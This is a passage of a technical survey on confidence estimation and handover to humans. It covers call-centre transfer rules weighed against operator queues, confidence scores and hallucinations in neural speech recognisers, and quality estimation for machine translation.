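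This is probably because its accuracy came largely from easy cases. It found 98.5% of the exchanges with no speech, which are obvious from the recogniser's log. But it classed about a quarter of the wrong-task exchanges as understood and recognised only 23% of those with a wrong number. Such errors can lead to the wrong outcome for a call without anyone noticing.

The way Walker and colleagues trained the call-level rules may also have mattered. When they trained the rules on the human labels and then ran them with the automatic ones, accuracy fell to 77.4%, slightly below the result with no such labels. Training on the automatic labels lets the rules account for the predictor's errors, which they can't learn from perfect labels. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, but the reasoning applies wherever one model's confidence score is an input to another.

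The best result after two exchanges, 80.3%, came from combining the automatic predictor with inputs that were not specific to AT&T's tasks, such as speech length and the number of repeated questions. Walker and colleagues took this as a sign that their method would work on other dialogue systems. They did not test it on any others, and had not yet built the rules into AT&T's system.

### Microsoft's switchboard

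AT&T's rules don't depend on whether an operator is free. Horvitz and Paek at Microsoft made the operators' workload half of the decision. They studied VoiceDialer, which answered Microsoft's internal directory calls. The caller said a name, and the system tried to match it to one of more than 20,000 address book entries. It sent the caller to an operator if it decided that the name wasn't there or if it made too many mistakes. No session lasted more than four steps.

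The logs covered about 60,000 sessions over roughly a year. In *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007), they report that 45% of sessions ended in success. In 25% the caller asked for an operator, in 13% the caller hung up, and in 12% the system reached its limit on mistakes. In the remaining 6% it decided that the name was not in the directory. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

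Some of those failures had little to do with speech recognition. Their patent application, *Ideal transfer of call handling from automated systems to human operators* (2005), reports that in 31% of sessions the caller never tried to say a name. Excluding those sessions, the success rate was 66%. Over several months, callers seemed to be learning to ask for an operator straight away. A better confidence score doesn't help people who have given up on a system, because they leave before it has anything to score.

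For the callers who did speak, Horvitz and Paek trained two kinds of model for each of the four steps. One gives the probability of each possible ending to the session, and the other estimates how long the session will last given a particular ending. Both are Bayesian networks, which represent how quantities such as a call's length and the recogniser's scores depend on one another. At each step, the recogniser produced a list of candidate names with confidence scores. The most informative inputs included how the scores were distributed across that list and whether a name from the first turn came up again in later turns.

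After the first step, the outcome model was right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for always guessing the most common outcome. Its accuracy fell to 77% at the second step and 69% at the third, then rose to 81% at the fourth. AT&T's predictions improved as calls went on. The difference probably arose because each set of AT&T results covered the same test calls, while VoiceDialer's easy calls finished early and left the hard ones. By the third step, guessing the most common outcome was right only half the time. After the first step, the duration estimates were off by an average of 4.3 seconds for calls that ended in success and 10.4 seconds for calls that reached the limit on mistakes.

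### Comparing the rest of the call with the queue

The transfer rule aims to minimise the caller's total time. Let w be the current wait for an operator, and for each possible outcome, let p be its probability and t the remaining time with the machine. The expected time if the caller stays with the machine is

T = sum of p × t over the outcomes without an operator + sum of p × (t + w) over the outcomes that end with an operator.

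The system should transfer the caller as soon as T exceeds w. It repeats the comparison at every step, using new estimates and the latest wait.

Suppose a caller has an equal chance of succeeding with the machine in 30 seconds or failing after 60 seconds and then waiting w seconds for an operator. Staying with the machine takes 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (60 + w) = 45 + w/2 seconds on average. An immediate transfer takes w seconds, so it is quicker if w is under 90. On a quiet day with a 20-second wait, transferring saves 35 seconds. On a busy day with a three-minute wait, it takes 45 seconds longer. The right decision therefore depends on the wait as well as the probability of success, which is 0.5 on both days.

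If the chance of success is p instead of 0.5, the transfer is quicker when w is below 30 + 60 × (1 − p)/p seconds. Turned round, this gives a confidence threshold for each length of queue:

| Wait for an operator | Transfer if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 1 |
| 45 seconds | 0.80 |
| 90 seconds | 0.50 |
| 180 seconds | 0.29 |
| 270 seconds | 0.20 |

Chow's rule sets one threshold from fixed penalties. Here the penalty for a handover changes from minute to minute, so the threshold does too. The penalty for a failure also changes, because callers whom the machine fails join the same queue. The wait therefore appears on both sides of the comparison, so doubling it from 90 to 180 seconds does not make the machine the better choice for every caller.

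The first row shows a weakness of counting only the caller's time. When the queue is short enough, the rule transfers callers who are certain to succeed with the machine, which saves them a few seconds but takes up an operator's attention. Horvitz and Paek therefore outline a fuller version that separately weighs time with the machine, time in the queue, the operator's work and the loss of a customer who hangs up. In the fifty-fifty example, suppose the company values an operator's work on one call as highly as 40 seconds of the caller's time. The limit then drops from 90 seconds to 50, and callers who are certain to succeed always stay with the machine. Horvitz and Paek had no figures for how much callers dislike recognition errors or how likely they are to hang up while waiting, which a company would need to use the fuller version.

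They also point out that the rule is greedy, because it compares transferring now with letting the machine carry on to the end and ignores the option of transferring a little later. If the same caller faces a 60-second wait for an operator, staying to the end takes 75 seconds on average, so the rule transfers the caller at once. But suppose one more question, taking 10 seconds, would show whether the call is going to succeed. Half of the callers would then finish in 30 seconds and the other half would reach an operator after 70, for an average of 50 seconds, which is 10 seconds less than transferring at once. AT&T's results suggest that this could matter in practice, since one more exchange made the predictions there much better.

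### Simulations on logged calls

Horvitz and Paek tested the policy by replaying logged calls they had kept out of the training data. At each step, the simulator ran the models on what the system knew by then and checked whether the rule would have transferred the caller. They varied the assumed wait from zero to 120 seconds.

The first test covered callers who had asked for an operator, 257 in one set of test calls and 303 in another. With no wait, the rule would have transferred all of them before they asked, because any remaining time with the machine is longer than a wait of zero. As the wait grew, the share transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve. The second test covered everyone who had reached an operator by any route, 2,115 and 2,217 callers in the two sets. The share again fell along an S-shaped curve, but less steeply, and the average time saved per call was larger and more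 variable.

The two sets of calls came from the most and the least accurate of ten outcome models. Average savings in the first test were similar for both, though at longer waits they varied more with the less accurate model. When the queue is short, the choice is usually obvious and a rough estimate is enough. Accuracy matters more once the wait is about as long as the rest of the call.

These two tests leave out callers whom VoiceDialer served successfully, so they don't show how many of those callers the rule would have sent to an operator unnecessarily. In another simulation, with waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, transferring callers according to the rule made sessions shorter on average and less variable in length.

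All of the simulations held the wait fixed, however many callers the rule transferred. In a real call centre, transfers lengthen the queue. Suppose calls arrive at random and one operator takes 30 seconds per call on average. With one call a minute, the operator is busy half the time, and callers wait an average of 30 seconds in the standard queueing model. The average wait rises to two minutes at 1.6 calls a minute, and to four and a half at 1.8. A rule that transfers callers freely when the queue is short can therefore soon create a long one. Because the rule uses the current wait, it will then transfer fewer callers, but only after the queue has formed.

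Horvitz and Paek assumed that a single transfer makes little difference in a large organisation, and suggested using queueing models to decide how many operators to employ. Paek and Horvitz (2004), in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, had already combined predictions of failure with a model of call volume and service time. Here too, they estimated how the procedure would have performed on logged calls. Neither team reported results from running a transfer policy on live calls, so there is no evidence on how callers or operators would have reacted.

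### When the staff changed

VoiceDialer also got worse while it was in use. When Microsoft introduced the system, experts tuned it and added common pronunciations for many employees' names, but they did not keep this up regularly. As people left the company and others joined, the recogniser became less accurate on names, even though the software had not changed. The system's operators noticed the drop during lulls in maintenance.

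Horvitz and Paek proposed continually logging calls and retraining the models that predict outcomes and durations. The recogniser would still misrecognise new employees' names, but the models would estimate a lower chance of success, and the rule would send more callers to operators. Once the recogniser had been tuned, the estimates would rise again. Horvitz and Paek also made the date of the call an input to the models, because the recogniser's performance could change as employees came and went. This regular recalibration suits a switchboard well, since the log records how each session ended and nobody has to transcribe it.

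Learning from such a log has two difficulties. First, the log counts a session as a success when the system recognises a name and puts the call through, which may include some callers connected to the wrong person. At AT&T, about one test call in eight ended with the wrong task completed, and these errors were found only because people transcribed the calls and labelled what each caller had asked for. Second, a transfer cuts the automated conversation short. If the policy transfers every caller with a certain kind of name, the log stops showing whether the machine could have handled them, and the estimates for those names can't be corrected after the recogniser improves. Letting a small random share of these calls continue with the machine would provide the missing outcomes, though some of those callers would get worse service.

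### Queue length in later systems

The same decision has since been studied in online chat, where *Time to Transfer* (2020) uses a model to monitor a customer-service conversation and predict when the chatbot should hand over to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a limited pool of experts. The policy defers when the answer's chance of being right is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the backlog grows.

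They set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a referral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of clearing one question in each round. Without a queue, Chow's rule would put the confidence threshold at 0.75. At the end of a run, when a referral can no longer delay any later question, their formulas give a threshold of 0.69 if no questions are waiting and 0.27 if five are. An answer with a 50% chance of being wrong would then go to an expert if the queue were empty, but straight to the user if five questions were waiting.

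Saketos and colleagues also treat the relation between confidence and accuracy as something to learn during use, but their data has the opposite gap from VoiceDialer's, because the system gets feedback only on the questions it defers. If it overestimated accuracy at some confidence level at first, it would not defer those questions and so would never correct the estimate. Their method therefore starts with the most pessimistic estimate for every level and raises it only as expert answers come in.

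The simulations used real question sets and an artificial queue. On mathematics problems, where the confidence score was informative, taking it at face value did about as well as the learning methods. On medical exam questions, where the score was nearly uninformative, taking it at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. Knowing the queue length helps little if the confidence score is wrong.

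The decision is hardest when the machine gets worse while the queue gets longer, because lower reliability is a reason to hand over more cases and a longer queue is a reason to hand over fewer. This could have happened at Microsoft during a wave of hiring. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) analyses the problem with a mathematical model and simulations. It shows that the machine should hand over more cases if its lower reliability raises the expected cost of errors by more than it raises the cost of adding to the queue. The paper also proves that no threshold works if risky cases arrive faster, on average, than people can handle them. Suppose ten cases arrive each minute. In normal periods two of them are too risky to automate, and in bad periods, which make up a quarter of the time, five are. People then have to handle an average of 2.75 cases a minute. If they can manage only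 2.5, either the queue grows without end or some risky cases go through unchecked, so the organisation has to hire more people or accept fewer cases.

Leaving more directory calls to the machine on a busy day is reasonable, because a failure delays the caller by perhaps another minute. The argument is much weaker for an AI agent about to make a payment or delete a file. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling such agents, compares the expected wait for an operator with the time in which the action can still be undone. If no operator can review the case within that time, the system must treat the action as refused. A long queue therefore stops the agent, whereas Horvitz and Paek's rule would let the machine carry on. For example, if a payment can be recalled for ten minutes and the queue is twenty minutes long, the agent does not pay. This protects the account holder from a wrong payment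 but also blocks correct ones whenever the operators are busy. Because the number of refusals depends on staffing as well as on how readily the agent asks for help, *SARC* requires designers to set the two together.

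## Neural speech recognisers that are confidently wrong

The recognisers at AT&T and Microsoft combined separate acoustic and language models. Over the past decade, developers have largely replaced that design with a single neural network that learns from recordings and their transcripts. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the audio into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, outputs the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a confidence score again comes free with the transcript. For the token y_t at step t, the score is

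P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, A),

which is the probability of that token given the audio A and every token the decoder has already output.

A rich lattice is impractical for a neural decoder because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. In the "fifty boxes" example, one "boxes" link served both "fifty" and "fifteen" because its weight was the same after either word. A neural decoder gives "boxes" a different probability after each possible beginning and has to compute each one separately. If 17 words have two plausible readings each, a lattice can hold them all in a few dozen links, but a tree with a separate branch for every beginning needs 262,142 links. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, say that calculating word posteriors under these conditions takes a prohibitive amount of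 computation. The obvious substitute is the decoder's own probability, averaged over the tokens of a word.

### Why the raw probabilities run too high

Suppose a caller says "forty", but the decoder outputs "for" with a probability of 0.5 and then "tea" with a probability of 0.95. The 0.95 is the probability of "tea" if "for" is right, so it leaves out the doubt about "for". If "tea" makes sense only after "for", the probability that the caller said "tea" is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. A lattice containing both "forty" and "for tea" would have given roughly that figure.

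Training adds to the problem because it usually supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, and so never adjusts the probabilities the decoder assigns after its own mistakes. Large networks also tend to be overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found with image classifiers.

Li and colleagues compared a neural recogniser with a conventional one on audiobook recordings. With every utterance included, both had word error rates of 7% to 8%. They then discarded utterances with confidence scores below a threshold, and raised the threshold step by step. For the conventional recogniser, the error rate of the remaining utterances fell steadily. For the neural one, it rose sharply when the threshold was near the top of the scale. An operator who raised the threshold to be safe could have ended up with worse transcripts.

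The raw probabilities also depend on training settings that developers choose for other reasons. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain of the correct token. When Li and colleagues switched it off, the probabilities ranked tokens better, but the word error rate on clean recordings rose from 7.5% to 10.6%. Most developers would keep label smoothing to get more accurate transcripts and accept the worse probabilities.

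Some confidence scores are too low, however. A recogniser chooses the transcript with the best total score, so it sometimes picks a token that was the decoder's second choice at that step. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, point out that a second choice can't have a probability above one half, even when it is correct. A single correction curve cannot fix both the low scores of some correct tokens and the high scores of some wrong ones.

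### A second network for the scores

Li and colleagues left the recogniser unchanged and trained a small second network, called a confidence estimation module, to predict whether each token is correct. Its inputs are a summary of the part of the audio the decoder is using at that step, the decoder's internal state, and a numerical representation of the chosen token. One layer of 256 units and an output layer turn these into a score between 0 and 1. The module adds 0.4% to the recogniser's 184 million parameters.

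The labels come from aligning the recogniser's output with the true transcript, using the fewest possible substitutions, insertions and deletions. Matching tokens are labelled 1, and substituted or inserted tokens are labelled 0. If the caller said "send fifty boxes" and the output is "send fifteen boxes", the labels are 1, 0, 1. Training then adjusts the module to bring its scores closer to the labels, while the recogniser's parameters stay fixed.

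The module learns from the same 100 hours of audiobooks as the recogniser, which makes few errors on recordings it was trained on. A module trained on few errors will learn to give everything a high score. Li and colleagues therefore blanked out more of the audio to cause more errors, and used eight candidate transcripts for each utterance.

They report NCE and an AUC that differs from the one defined earlier. This AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of accepted words that are correct and recall is the share of correct words that are accepted. A random ranking gets an AUC equal to the share of all words that are correct, so values close to 1 are less impressive than they look.

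On clean audiobook recordings, the module raised the AUC for words from 0.981 to 0.990 and the NCE, measured after recalibration, from 0.269 to 0.350. The module's scores needed recalibration too. On harder audiobook recordings, their NCE was 0.039 before recalibration, compared with 0.139 for the raw probabilities. After both were recalibrated, the module's NCE was 0.270, compared with 0.195 for the probabilities.

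For a test on unfamiliar speech, they used people reading articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. They fitted the recalibration on audiobooks, so nothing in the system had been adapted to the new recordings. They also tried adding a separate language model, which many developers use to improve a neural recogniser's choice of words:

| Wall Street Journal test | Word error rate | AUC, raw | AUC, module | NCE, raw | NCE, module |
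|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 18.7% | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.230 | 0.280 |
| With language model | 17.7% | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.159 | 0.266 |

A random ranking would have an AUC of at least 0.81 here, and the module closed about half of the gap between the raw probabilities and a perfect score. The gain in NCE was smaller, and the module's scores removed only 28% of the uncertainty about which words were right.

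Adding the language model improved the transcripts but made the raw probabilities a worse guide to whether the words were right. This is probably because the recogniser now chose words by a combined score, while the raw probability still came from the decoder alone. The module, which took the language model's probability as an extra input, became only slightly less reliable. A developer who tracked only the word error rate would have missed that the confidence scores had got worse, and would have had to redo any threshold set before the change.

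### Talks, telephone calls and other languages

News articles read aloud are still fairly close to audiobooks. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a recogniser and two confidence modules on audiobooks, with one module scoring words and the other scoring whole utterances. They tested them on TED talks, where the word error rate was 9.4%, and on Switchboard telephone conversations, where it was 28.3%. Both modules were better than the raw probabilities at ranking correct output above incorrect output, but the advantage tended to shrink as the speech became less like an audiobook. The utterance module cut the equal error rate by about half on the talks and by less than a quarter on the calls.

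Their remedies are for an operator who has recordings and written text from the new domain but no transcripts of the recordings. In the first, the recogniser transcribes the new recordings, and these transcripts are treated as correct when training the module. The recogniser then transcribes the same recordings with parts of the audio blanked out, and the module learns to predict which tokens differ from the first transcripts. In the second remedy, a language model trained on the new text supplies extra inputs to the module. On the talks, the first remedy alone cut the equal error rate for words from 18.3% to 16.4%. The second alone gave 18.6%, and the two together gave 16.1%.

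For an operator, the most telling result is the number of utterances with at least one error among the 200 with the highest scores:

| Score | TED talks | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 97 | 115 |
| Module trained on audiobooks | 51 | 46 |
| Module with both remedies | 37 | 34 |

With raw probabilities, more than half of the highest-scoring telephone utterances contained an error. The remedies helped a lot, but more than one in six of the top utterances still contained an error. The first remedy is also limited because, if the recogniser always mishears a name in the same way, the training labels will mark the error as correct.

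The audiobook module did not improve every measure on the talks either. Its expected calibration error was better than that of the raw probabilities, at 3.4% against 6.2%, but its NCE for words was worse, at 0.122 against 0.168. A few very confident errors could produce this pattern. With both remedies, the NCE rose to 0.347 and the calibration error fell to 1.9%.

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, used a whole recogniser as the module. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings. They made a copy and replaced its last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the copy's decoder to score each word of a finished transcript, given the audio. The training data was Common Voice, a collection of 1,700 hours of sentences read by volunteers. They tested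 it on that collection and eight others, comparing it with Whisper's raw probabilities and with a conventional module of 96 million parameters. These are some of the results, using the ordinary AUC:

| Test recordings | Raw probabilities | Module | Copy of Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| Dinner parties | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.898 |
| European Parliament | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.773 |
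| Portuguese audiobooks | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.863 |

Aggarwal and colleagues describe the module as consistently better than the raw probabilities, but in their own results its AUC was lower on five of the eight unfamiliar collections. The large copy had the highest AUC on all nine collections. A copy of the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, did worse than the raw probabilities on three of them, so the method alone is not enough. The large copy's advantage probably comes from its size and its much broader training, but the operator has to run a second large model on every recording.

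The copy also works on other companies' recognisers, because it needs only the audio and the transcript. On one commercial service, it reached an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.862 for the vendor's own scores. An operator who buys a recogniser can therefore check its scores without access to its internals.

Labelled recordings from the new domain may still matter more than the module's design. Jia and Van hamme built a confidence module with only a few hundred parameters, which uses the scores and ranks of the tokens the recogniser considered. The recogniser's raw word scores had a calibration error of only 1.7% on audiobooks but 23.8% on Common Voice, where its word error rate was 45.8%. A module trained on audiobooks reduced the calibration error on Common Voice only to 18.6%. After training on 20,000 Common Voice utterances, the same module reduced it to 2.3%, with no change to the recogniser.

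### Missing words

If a caller says "don't send fifty boxes" and the transcript reads "send fifty boxes", all three words are correct and deserve high scores. The missing "don't" gets no score because it isn't in the transcript. Jia and Van hamme exclude missing words from their experiments for this reason, as do most evaluations of word confidence.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, trained a module at Google to predict how many words are missing from each gap between recognised words, as well as before the first word and after the last. These predictions and the expected number of wrong words together give an estimate of the utterance's word error rate. If the three words in "send fifty boxes" each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the module predicts 0.8 missing words, the estimated error rate is (0.03 + 0.8) / (3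 + 0.8), or 22%. The word scores alone would give an estimate of 1%.

On Google voice searches, predicting missing words reduced the typical error of this kind of estimate only from 0.226 to 0.216 and barely improved the ranking of utterances (AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.767). Training the module to predict directly whether the whole utterance was error-free raised the AUC to 0.810. In one example, the recogniser dropped the street name "upsal" and output "absolut" for the next word, "at". With both extra tasks, the score for "absolut" fell from 0.62 to 0.24, which would direct a reviewer to the right place, but another wrong word in the same utterance, "greene", still scored 0.92.

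More recent systems use such predictions to decide when to ask the speaker to repeat something. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a separate detector for missing words that works on the audio frames, so it can flag speech for which the recogniser output nothing. The system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) predicts errors and the number of missing words while the person is still talking. It quotes the words on either side of the doubtful passage and asks what came between them.

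They also changed the labels, using conversations recorded by both a distant and a close microphone to train the scorer to predict where the two transcripts would differ. The score therefore estimates whether a clearer repetition would fix the error, which is a better basis for asking the speaker to repeat than the chance of an error alone. For example, if the recogniser has written "there" for "their", repeating the word more clearly won't help.

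Parashar and colleagues tested the scorer on two collections of meetings and two of dinner parties. At a threshold where 70% of flagged tokens were real errors, it found 10% to 49% of the errors, compared with 2.5% to 44% for an earlier Google module. Most errors on distant microphones went unflagged at that threshold. Asking for repetitions cut the word error rate by up to 24%.

### Text with no speech behind it

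Neural recognisers can also output fluent sentences that match nothing in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. The best-known study of these is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers then hand-checked the recordings for which the two runs differed by several tokens and the output was longer than the true transcript.

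Whisper's transcripts contained invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript went on to describe mixing softened butter in a bowl, and its second described dipping sticks in egg wash. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. Invented text appeared for 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia and 15% for the rest, and invented text was more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech.

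By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced it, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from five other companies, found no comparable text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, later tested recognisers on noise without speech. Four recognisers from developers other than OpenAI output text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own system, which learns to estimate how uncertain the audio is, did so for 4.5%.

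Whisper's hallucination rate depends heavily on the test sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% for one large version on non-speech audio. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version on another set. They found signs of hallucination in the encoder before the decoder had output any text. Adjusting the encoder's internal values cut the rate to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no such loss.

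Detecting invented text in real speech is harder. Running the recogniser twice reveals it only if the text changes between runs, and Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed cases where it did not. Whisper often produces the same phrases from noise, and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the most common ones so that developers could filter them out. But people also say these phrases. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues found in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) that checking transcripts of companies' earnings calls against the list gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

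Whisper's built-in warnings did little better. They are the average token probability, a measure of repetition, and an estimate of the chance that nobody is speaking. A classifier using all three reached an F1 score of 24%. F1 combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that are right, and is high only if both are. A large language model given only the transcripts reached 33%, even after Jasiński and colleagues supplied it with information about Whisper's typical hallucinations. A network that used the decoder's internal states reached 62% on the test recordings, with an AUC of 0.85. It found two-thirds of the hallucinations, and 58% of its alarms were right. Nearly all the hallucinations that every method missed were single short words, such as "was".

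Those alarms would be much less reliable where hallucinations are rare. The figures imply a false alarm on about 9% of clean transcripts. If the detector performed equally well on recordings like those in *Careless Whisper*, where 1.4% had invented text, it would flag more than 90 of every 1,000 transcripts, but only about nine of those flagged would contain invented text. A hospital might accept that for medical notes, since a reviewer would still skip nine out of ten transcripts, but about a third of the hallucinations would go unchecked.

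### Language models that take speech as input

Some language models can now answer questions about a recording without transcribing it first. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five confidence measures on three such models. Measures based on token probabilities were mostly the weakest, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.73 on four general tests. Semantic entropy did better, at 0.67 to 0.84. This method groups several of a model's answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

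The ranking of the measures was less stable on questions that the audio could not answer and on questions about sounds that were not there. A third kind of measure is the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true. For Audio Flamingo 3, this measure had an AUC of 0.89 on the unanswerable questions but only 0.44, worse than guessing, on the questions about absent sounds. A developer who chose it based on the first test would have done badly on the second.

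Kuan and colleagues also tried passing uncertain questions to a slower mode, in which the model describes the audio and then reasons step by step. For one model, this raised accuracy on one test from 71% to 76%. On another test, the slower mode was less accurate than answering directly (54% against 59%), and passing it the uncertain questions lowered accuracy to 58%. A handover to a slower mode or a human reviewer helps only if the recipient does better on the cases it receives.

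Semantic entropy fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model, on 235 questions that could not be answered from the recordings. It answered 94% of them, and 70% even when the prompt allowed it to say that it didn't know. For 92% of the questions, all ten sampled responses led to the same verdict, so there was almost no disagreement to measure. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.51 for predicting which questions the model would answer.

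A small network that read the model's internal state before it output anything reached 0.77. This suggests that, much as in Whisper, that state contains some information about missing evidence that the model's answers do not show. The figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it was the best of sixteen versions and there were only 25 questions out of 235 that the model would not answer.

The same researchers tested a two-stage system, in which Whisper transcribed the recording and a text-only language model answered from the transcript. The system wrongly answered 11% of the unanswerable questions when a synthetic voice read the passages, and 66% when people read the same passages. The synthetic voice was easier to transcribe, and a developer who tested only with it would have concluded that the system declined when it should.

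## Predicting translation quality without a reference

A caller's order for fifty boxes has one correct transcript, but a sentence can have many good translations. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an Estonian sentence from Wikipedia, "Siis aga võib tekkida seesmise ja välise vaate vahele lõhe". A person translated it as "This could however lead to a split between the inner and outer view". A machine produced "Then there may be a split between internal and external viewpoints", which the paper presents as a high-quality translation. The two versions share only the words "a", "split", "between" and "and", so the machine's word error rate measured against the human version is 69%, even though the only meaning it loses is "however".

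Quality estimation means predicting how good a machine translation is without a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. An operator has no reference, because anyone who already has one doesn't need the machine's version.

### The 2003 workshop

A team at a 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University carried confidence estimation over from speech recognition to translation. Their report, *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004), notes that it is not obvious what "correct" means for a translation and proposes several definitions. The team used data from a Chinese–English evaluation that NIST ran in 2003.

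One team scored whole translated sentences against references by word error rate and by the NIST score, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the references. They labelled the best 5%, or in other experiments the best 30%, as correct and the rest as incorrect. According to *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009), the team then computed 91 features of each translation and trained neural networks and a simpler probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) to predict the label. They tested each feature alone and also left out each one in turn, but none was significantly more useful than the others.

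Automatic labels let the team train on 500,000 to 80 million examples, drawn from about 5,000 source sentences with 101 to 16,384 candidate translations each. But the labels were poor. A 30% cut-off marks three in ten translations as correct however good or bad the system is, and *Improving the Confidence of Machine Translation Quality Estimates* (Specia, Saunders and colleagues, 2009) objects that there is no reason to expect exactly that share to be good. The labels also penalise unusual wording, as the Estonian example shows. According to a short review in *Quality Estimation of English-Hindi Outputs using Naive Bayes Classifier* (2013), the resulting estimates did not help in a range of evaluation tasks.

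Quirk (2004), in *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, tested whether a few human labels would work better than many automatic ones. Six people rated each of 500 translations of Spanish technical text from 1 to 4, and Quirk counted an average of 3 or more as good. He trained on 350 of them and tested on the other 150. For comparison, he trained the same methods on 15,000 sentences with the workshop's kind of label. These are the AUCs for finding the translations that people rated as good:

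| Training data | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 350 sentences, human ratings | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 15,000 sentences, best 5% by word error rate | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 15,000 sentences, best 30% by word error rate | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A test on 150 sentences is too small to settle small differences, but training on human ratings worked better with both methods, even with a fortieth of the data. When Quirk used the score to choose between his system's translation and a competitor's, the average rating rose only slightly, from 2.51 to 2.55. Always choosing the better translation would have given 2.65.

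### Which words are right?

Ueffing, a member of the workshop team, later studied single words. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) adapted the word posterior probability from speech recognition, adding up the probabilities of all candidate translations that contain a word. In speech, competing words occupy the same stretch of audio. Translated words have no such shared timing, and their positions can shift from one candidate to another. In the running example, "internal" is the eighth word, but it becomes the ninth if the system adds "however" before it.

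Ueffing and Ney therefore had to decide what counted as the same word in two candidates. On translations of French technical manuals, giving every word the more common label, correct or incorrect, was wrong for 42.2% of words. Posterior probabilities that required the word to be in the same position reduced this only slightly, to 39.7%. Aligning each pair of candidates with the fewest edits and then counting the matching words reduced it to 31.3%.

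Researchers also had to decide which words counted as correct. One definition requires a word to align with the same word in a reference translation, while another only requires it to appear somewhere in the reference. With two references, one can use the closer one or accept a word that matches either. In one set of translated European Parliament speeches, 69.8% of the words were correct under the strictest of these definitions, and 81.5% of the same words were correct under the loosest. A confidence score that is perfectly calibrated under the strictest definition will therefore be off by almost 12 percentage points on average under the loosest, which cannot happen with a transcript.

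### Better targets

An alternative target is HTER, the number of edits a translator makes to correct the machine's output, divided by the length of the corrected version. Because the reference is now a corrected version of the output itself, legitimate differences in wording don't count as errors. Someone who only inserts "however" in the running example makes one edit in a 12-word sentence, for a score of 8%, compared with 69% against the independent reference. But the score depends on the translator, since another might leave the sentence alone or also change "viewpoints" to "views". Fomicheva and colleagues also cite work that questions whether HTER is reliable enough for evaluating quality estimators.

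Editing time is closer to what a translation company pays for, but it is even noisier. Specia, Saunders and colleagues could not use it because it varied too much between sentences of similar length and quality, even for the same translator. Instead, they asked professional translators to rate translations from 1 (translate again from scratch) to 4 (usable as it is).

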